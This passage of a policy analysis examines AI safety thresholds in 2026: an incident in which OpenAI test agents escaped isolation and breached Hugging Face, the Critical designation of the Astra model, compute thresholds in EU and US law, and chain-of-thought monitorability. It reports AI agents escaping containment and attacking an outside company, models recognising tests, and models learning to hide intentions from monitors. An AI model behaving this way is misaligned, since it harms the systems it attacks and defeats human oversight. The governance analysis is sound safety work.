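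In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards so the company could measure their full ability. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They escaped the isolation OpenAI had set up and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

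According to OpenAI, Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the break-in to an unreleased model, while OpenAI's account refers to "models". OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, so none of the models involved had that rating. It had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. An unreleased model might not have had a final rating, since the framework normally requires one only before deployment.

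The damage was also far below the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI could argue that its thresholds had not missed the kind of catastrophe they were meant to prevent. But the agents had gotten out of a test and attacked an outside company, and a more capable model that did the same could cause much more damage.

### Astra, from first warning to release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily told the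 administration about the delay. The article also suggests that no leading AI company had previously slowed one of its own models over cyber concerns.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, developers score a model's outputs and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research systems and monitor more of what its models did.

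This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that the pause did not cover all research, training or products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, though it delayed training its next model that autumn.

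It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown resulted from the capability trigger. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, however, it said it had taken the two-week pause after the break-in to make its training systems more secure. The break-in and the capability trigger probably both contributed, so the pause is weak evidence that the Critical threshold alone would have interrupted training.

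OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

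In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. One reason was a simulation based on the test that had led to the break-in. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of the runs, while Astra did so in none.

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that a large group of agents would behave well. Even if Astra had made no attempt in 100 independent runs, the chance of an attempt could still be as high as 3 percent per run, by the rule of three. At that rate, a group of 1,000 agents would make about 30 attempts. Astra might also have recognised the simulation as a test.

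OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. It warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows that by 26 October it had published an addendum to Astra's system card for another model.

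### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI complied depends partly on when the rule took effect. By 1 September, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it had already introduced stricter controls and could argue that no halt was necessary.

If the rule took effect on 7 August, the case is less clear, because some training and testing of Astra continued. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws, supports the earlier date because it says OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI could reply that it announced stricter controls on 7 August and allowed only work that met them to continue. The framework did not define a Critical standard, so outsiders cannot check whether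 those controls were strict enough.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before a model reached the Critical level, but it did not. It had to decide what safeguards Astra needed while the model was in development and delays were costing it money. A company in that position has a strong incentive to choose a standard it can meet quickly. If OpenAI had published the standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared it with what the company did in August.

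On 18 August OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, but it does not appear to have published the new version by early December. In the meantime it published broader documents. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, groups safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would be a capability trigger for the whole industry.

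### Safety documentation before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run, whether or not the model has reached a dangerous level. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, of the kind engineers use in aviation and nuclear power.

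*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. After the training team makes its case for a run, someone else looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training should pause automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI should also be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the case.

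OpenAI had already begun to follow these guidelines internally. On the same day, it announced that it had paused training of its newest model (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). It did so because of a growing number of reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly.

The documentation requirement resembles the authorisation a company needs before giving a new drug to a human. It applies to every frontier RL run, even if tests of the previous model were reassuring, and the people who want to go ahead have to make the case. Nobody has to measure capability to decide whether the requirement applies, because a company always knows when it is about to train a model. But OpenAI's own leaders approve its training runs, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's approval.

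The requirement's value also depends on the quality of the arguments it produces. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Three days before OpenAI published its guidelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it was premature to talk of verifying such cases. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a test of its behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to pass the test.

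Outside reviewers can at least look for mistakes the company has missed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations examine, from inside the company, its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

### Why the thresholds missed the break-in

One explanation for the miss is that the Critical threshold was too high. OpenAI required the strongest precautions during development only for models that could attack many well-protected systems without help. Models without a Critical rating then attacked a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in the simulation suggests that even a model rated High would attack systems outside its task. On this view, OpenAI should have required strong safeguards during development for models rated High or above.

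The High level already required some precautions inside the company. A model rated High for cybersecurity needed security controls during development and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. Fifteen months before the break-in, OpenAI had warned in the framework that a model able to get around its isolation and monitoring could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. But the precautions against misalignment were tied to deployment, and it isn't clear that a test counted as deployment.

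The thresholds may therefore have applied at the wrong stage. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. The agents did not have those safeguards because they were taking a capability test. The framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since refusals would hide what the model can do. OpenAI thus had to run the model in one of its most dangerous forms to find out whether it had reached a threshold.

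Biologists study an unknown virus in a laboratory that would be safe if the virus turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI could likewise decide how carefully to isolate a test based on the worst result it might reasonably expect. It had already taken a similar approach to new models. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes planning as though each new model could reach the High level. But planning for that level was not enough to contain the agents in July.

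The danger may also have come from a new arrangement of agents, tools and access, which no rating of a single model would have revealed. Suppose each agent independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of attempting an attack. A test with ten agents would have about a 1 percent chance of producing at least one attempt, while a test with 1,000 agents would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63). The risk may be higher if the agents can communicate, since one agent's discovery can encourage others to join in.

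OpenAI had other evidence that new conditions could produce new failures. It had given a few staff access to a model designed to work on tasks for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, reported "novel failures" that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access.

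A novelty trigger could have required a separate review whenever a test used many more agents, ran for much longer or gave agents new tools. OpenAI could have increased the number of agents in steps. If each step could at most triple the number, going from 10 agents to 1,000 would take five steps, with a review of the agents' behaviour after each one. The framework similarly required OpenAI to reassess a model after a significant change in how it was deployed, but it did not clearly extend that rule to tests.

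The main advantage of such a trigger is that it would not have relied on OpenAI's estimate of what the model could do. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the model that broke in was not monitored because the company had underestimated it. Constantin quotes him as saying that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected". A precaution that depends on an estimate of capability may not be applied to a model that is more capable than expected, even though the unexpected capability is what makes the model dangerous.

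But a novelty trigger would have worked only if someone had recognised the arrangement as new. AI companies had been testing agents on cybersecurity tasks for years, and staff could easily have seen a larger test as routine. Axios reported in August that every major AI company had recently disclosed cyber incidents, which suggests the conditions behind them may have been fairly common. A rule based on the number of agents, hours and tools would leave less to judgment, but it would also delay many harmless experiments.

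## Compute thresholds and similarity exemptions in EU and US law

Laws in the EU, California and New York place extra duties on developers who train AI models with more than a set amount of compute, measured in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). This trigger leaves little to judgment, and it serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

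The compute threshold mainly determines which models the rules cover. For those models, the safeguards depend largely on capability thresholds that the developers write themselves, like the ones in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Companies that put these models on the EU market must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

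The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. For many language models, the total is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The six arises because a model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

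A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model takes 1.2 × 10^25, just over it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a model estimated in good faith at 9 × 10^24 could actually have taken as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the hours of use, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Running at half their top speed, 10,000 chips of the type in one of the Commission's examples would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

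A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, so it can be notified of a model before the model exists. Like the gain-of-function rules, this relies on a forecast, but here the provider controls the quantity it is forecasting.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model is an exception and lacks high-impact capabilities, using actual or forecast benchmark results (scores on standard tests). It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model still poses the risk even with good safeguards. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must still notify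 it again of any substantial change in the facts.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a criterion that has little to do with the model's capabilities. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons.

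According to the Commission, the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" rises as the most advanced models improve. A new model that would have been among the best in 2024 might therefore have a good case for exemption in 2026, although it is no safer than it would have been in 2024. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 avoids this problem.

### Why lawmakers count operations

The Commission uses compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also uses compute to identify general-purpose models, with a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, because it considers it infeasible to list precisely the abilities such a model must have. This threshold also has exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

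Compute thresholds also avoid some problems with capability tests. A model can score lower on a capability test because it was prompted poorly, refused to answer or recognised the test, but none of these changes how much compute was used to train it.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, accepts that training compute predicts the performance and risks of most existing language models reasonably well. It does so because these models share the same basic design and differ mainly in size and data. Compute is therefore least reliable as a proxy for new kinds of model, with which regulators also have the least experience.

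### How the count goes wrong

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same performance with fewer operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026 (10^25 ÷ 3^3), far below the threshold.

Leading developers train with more compute each year, so the 10^25 threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

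A fixed compute threshold can miss an efficient model that has acquired a dangerous ability while still covering large models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising the threshold would exclude some of those large models but miss more of the efficient, dangerous ones.

Another problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. If the training data is not public, it does count the compute used to generate that data, including compute used for outputs the developer discarded.

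For example, suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text. This takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. A developer then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated text, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, even though the small model may have acquired much of the large one's knowledge.

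Thresholds on training compute also exclude the computation a model performs when people use it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or tries many approaches and keeps the best. Osogami points out that much of the reasoning ability of AI agents comes from computation during use.

Adding a second threshold for computation during use would be difficult because regulators would struggle to say what counts as one run. Several people can run copies of an agent in parallel without knowing about each other, and an agent can save its results and continue from them later. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without supervision. In the simplest version, the limit rises by one action once experience has shown that the current limit is very low-risk. This is a novelty trigger, similar to raising the dose in a drug trial. But Osogami concedes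 that researchers currently have no better way to evaluate risks of human extinction than training compute.

The strongest defence of the EU's compute threshold is that it is only a first filter. A provider can rebut the presumption that a large model is dangerous, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Designation is the weaker remedy because providers don't have to tell the Commission that a model below the threshold may be dangerous, so someone else has to notice.

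The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold does not appear to have changed by early December.

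### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that signs this voluntary code sets its own risk tiers but must base them at least partly on what a model can do. It must add a safety margin and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

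The code reduces some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Second, the provider must know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, which is presumed if the provider developed it. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

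The new model then has to pass three tests:

- **Risk scenarios.** The provider does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- **Benchmark scores.** The new model scores no higher than the comparator on any relevant quick benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
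- **Known differences.** The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The provider applies these tests separately to each risk. For example, a model could be similarly safe with respect to biological weapons but not cyberattacks.

A model that passes doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk before release. After release, the provider doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study it. If the model passes for every risk the provider has identified, the provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report or make the updates that the code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models.

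The provider still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. The exemption therefore mainly removes checks by outsiders, who might have found a mistake in the provider's claim that the models are similar.

### A capability test and a novelty test together

The exemption combines a capability test, based on benchmark scores, with a novelty test, based on comparing designs and risk scenarios. A model has to pass both, so low scores alone would not qualify a model built in an unfamiliar way that made its reasoning much harder to monitor.

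The novelty test is fairly weak because a new design fails it only if the provider can foresee a material increase in risk. The usual argument for novelty triggers, though, is that people can't foresee what an unfamiliar thing will do. The code calls for a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty about the comparison, but it doesn't specify how wide.

The capability test also has a weakness, because a much more capable model could score about the same as its comparator on a saturated benchmark. This problem will grow as models saturate more of the quick benchmarks.

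The exemption is probably more useful for small, cheap models than for new flagship models, which usually score higher than their predecessors. It seems a sensible way to save effort, because companies would otherwise have to find outside evaluators for a model slightly worse than one those evaluators had already examined.

The same code exempts a model from all its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption depends only on capability, not on how the models' designs differ.

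### Whether comparisons can form a chain

The code's wording seems to prevent the drift seen in medical-device clearance, though not conclusively. A comparator released after July 2025 must have completed the "full" risk assessment, and the appendix describes a similarly safe model as one that may have skipped parts of it. On the most natural reading, a model that used the exemption can't serve as the comparator for another, so the provider would have to compare every later model with one that had completed the full assessment.

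But the code does not expressly forbid a chain. It requires external evaluation "unless" a model is similarly safe, so a provider could argue that a model without this evaluation has still completed every step that applied to it. If the AI Office accepted that argument and treated a gain of two percentage points as minor, ten such gains could raise a test score from 50 to 70 percent without external evaluation of any model after the first.

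The code also accepts models released before July 2025 as comparators, even if nobody assessed them under its rules. US law treats medical devices that were on sale before 1976 similarly. The danger is smaller with AI models, because a new model that does no better than one from early 2025 is now far behind the frontier.

If a comparator loses its status, for instance because new evidence suggests its risks are unacceptable, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The model can stay on sale during that time with less outside scrutiny than the code would otherwise require.

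### When a modified model counts as new

The EU treats a provider's own changes to a model differently from other companies' changes. The European Commission considers it the same model from the start of its main training run, however much the provider later trains or alters it. A provider therefore can't restart or escape its obligations by giving an update a new name.

Under the code, a provider must still update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include further training, new tools and more computation during use. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before releasing the changed model. The trigger is therefore whether the old safety argument still holds, which is probably a more useful test than whether the model is new.

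Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

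The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) will fall below this limit. Companies can therefore adapt models without taking on a large provider's duties. But a small amount of training can change which requests a model refuses. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit for modifying it is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training it to stop refusing dangerous requests might take 10 million tokens, or 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 500,000 times less than the limit.

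The Commission could still treat such a change as significant because the one-third figure is only indicative, but a company that relied on the figure alone would not identify it as significant. The guidelines also contain no rule for adding up successive modifications, so three companies could each add 30 percent of the original compute in turn and none would reach a third.

### California and New York

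California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. The total includes the original training and any fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications by the developer.

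SB 53 imposes its most demanding duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set those thresholds. A developer with less revenue has fewer duties, even if its model is equally capable. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford to comply, but it predicts danger poorly, since a new company could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything.

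A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a "new" frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require an outside evaluation.

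SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change requires a new report. This lets them use a better measure than compute, but it also gives them an incentive to call a change minor to avoid the extra work. Boeing had a similar incentive to describe its new flight-control software as an addition to an old system.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different test. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation computing cost more than $5 million, which addressed a gap in the EU's count. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

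Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act uses the $500 million revenue threshold, drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and largely follows California's rules on new and substantially modified models. It gives developers less time than California does to report safety incidents, and it creates an oversight office in New York's financial regulator.

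| | EU | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP, which a provider can rebut | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue line | None | $500 million for the fullest duties | $500 million |
| New or modified model | Full risk assessment before release, and again before a change that undermines it | Transparency report by the time of release | Largely as in California |
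| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither American law lets a developer rebut the compute threshold by showing that its model is harmless. This matters less than it would in the EU, because the main consequence is disclosure. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold must file some reports but can still release the model.

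### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models itself, ordering providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and imposing fines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that amendments in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

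The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. The office has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

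The code remains voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information and access.

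SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and California's attorney general can enforce it. From 2027 the state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates, which gives California a regular chance to reconsider its compute threshold. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

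Regulators still depend heavily on the companies' own definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to models is not enough, because providers also decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The similarity exemption already requires providers to disclose some of this to the AI Office, since they must explain how both the new model and its comparator meet the conditions. The public may never see that explanation, because providers don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

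## Rules and proposals tied to new ways of building AI

The rules described so far depend mainly on what a model can do or how much compute went into training it. A few rules and proposals apply instead when developers change how they build a model or what people use it for. China has had such a rule in force since before chatbots became popular.

### China's assessment of new technologies

Since 30 November 2018, China has required security assessments from online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows how broad this category is. It includes forums, chat groups, short videos, streaming and any other service through which people can express opinions or incite the public to act. A provider must carry out an assessment when:

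- it launches such a service or adds such a function to an existing one;
- it adopts a new technology that greatly changes the service and its influence on public opinion or mobilisation;
- its number of users rises so much that this influence changes greatly;
- unlawful or harmful information spreads in a way that suggests its security measures are not working;
- the authorities order an assessment in writing.

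The provider must submit a report before the launch in the first two cases and within 30 working days in the others. Providers may assess themselves, but officials review the reports and can inspect the premises.

The second condition is a mixed trigger because it requires both a new technology and a change in the service's influence. This avoids an assessment for every software update, but the provider decides whether a change is big enough. The third condition covers a service whose software stays the same while its audience grows, which a trigger tied only to technology would miss.

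In the assessment, providers must show that they verify users' identities, keep logs, control harmful content and have arrangements for helping the police. These requirements have little to do with the dangers that concern AI developers, and the 2018 list does not cover whether a system could help someone make a weapon.

A forerunner of the rule, for online news services, took effect in December 2017, according to China Justice Observer. The rule now applies to generative AI through measures the government issued in 2023. Under Article 17 of those measures, AI services able to influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* states that providers submit their assessment reports when they file with the authorities. A later national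 standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures.

The 2023 measures don't apply to research and development, or to business uses that don't serve the public directly. A Chinese company can therefore train a model in a completely new way and not need this assessment until it offers the model to the public.

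### Readable reasoning as a condition

Western proposals focus more on training, and especially on whether people can still read a model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. People or another AI model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that misbehaving models often write their plans openly, such as "Let's sabotage".

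The method works partly because of the way information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. Each time the model writes a token, information passes through a fixed number of layers, and it can return from a late layer to an early one only through the written text. If a model has 100 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation, a calculation with 1,000 consecutive steps takes at least ten passes through the layers, so intermediate results have to go through the text at least nine times. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language, but this isn't guaranteed. A model could also do the incriminating part of its reasoning within a single pass.

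Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which developers could lose this access:

- They could greatly increase RL that rewards only correct answers, which might let the text drift away from ordinary language.
- They could reward the text itself for being short or inoffensive, which might teach the model to leave things out.
- They could reward answers that look good, which might also affect the reasoning because the same weights produce both.
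- They could adopt an architecture that lets the model reason at length in numbers, without writing anything down.

Only some of these changes involve a new method, and the first could come from more of the same training. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure how well a monitor can use the text, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train or release. They also ask developers considering an architecture without readable reasoning to decide whether to go ahead, and to document that decision if they release the model. The recommendations include no fixed threshold or ban. The 41 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, worried that a firm commitment might block training methods that improve a model's behaviour but make its reasoning slightly less readable.

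Developers can measure some aspects of chain-of-thought monitorability with little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade each chain of thought on whether a reader could follow it and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

### What companies promised and what happened

The industry has adopted much of this advice as a voluntary norm. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) publishing test results and, "all else equal", not training the reasoning to "look nice". OpenAI went further with a policy against directly grading chains of thought during RL, because it had shown that a model can learn to hide bad intentions when developers reward it for well-behaved thoughts. *Reasoning models struggle to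 control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (OpenAI, March 2026) also promises to report related measurements in the company's system cards.

OpenAI then discovered that it had accidentally broken its own policy. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the scoring process had access to the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of readability but could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

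Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT) in about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was at least the company's second such incident, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

A novelty trigger works only if the developer knows that it is using a new training method, and in these accidents the training had changed without the responsible staff noticing. OpenAI found its errors with a new automated system, so any such rule may need to include software that checks what information the scoring process can access.

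*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers could publish and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

The most prominent dispute concerned OpenAI's Astra model. In September 2026 *The Information*, a technology news site, cited an anonymous source who said that Astra used "recurrent depth", which runs information through some of the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this helps a smaller model perform better but reduces its need to write down its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

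Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he did not deny the recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that he also said OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

GPT-6 Astra's system card acknowledged that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. That article translates Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). Raschka sees no evidence that the architecture was responsible, and thinks that better models need less intermediate reasoning because they make fewer mistakes.

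OpenAI followed part of the 2025 advice by reporting the decline. But Pachocki co-wrote that advice, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, and the public learned of the reported change in architecture from a leak. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had weighed the loss of readability before training the model.

### Judge the method or the result?

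Researchers disagree about whether a commitment should restrict architectures or require a measured result. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion about AI reasoning in a form that people can't read ("neuralese"), opens by proposing that companies should use a model internally only if it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers try to bring out that ability. A company could use any architecture as long as its monitoring could still catch such sabotage. Supporters add that clear evidence of harm would make it easier to persuade a company to drop a method.

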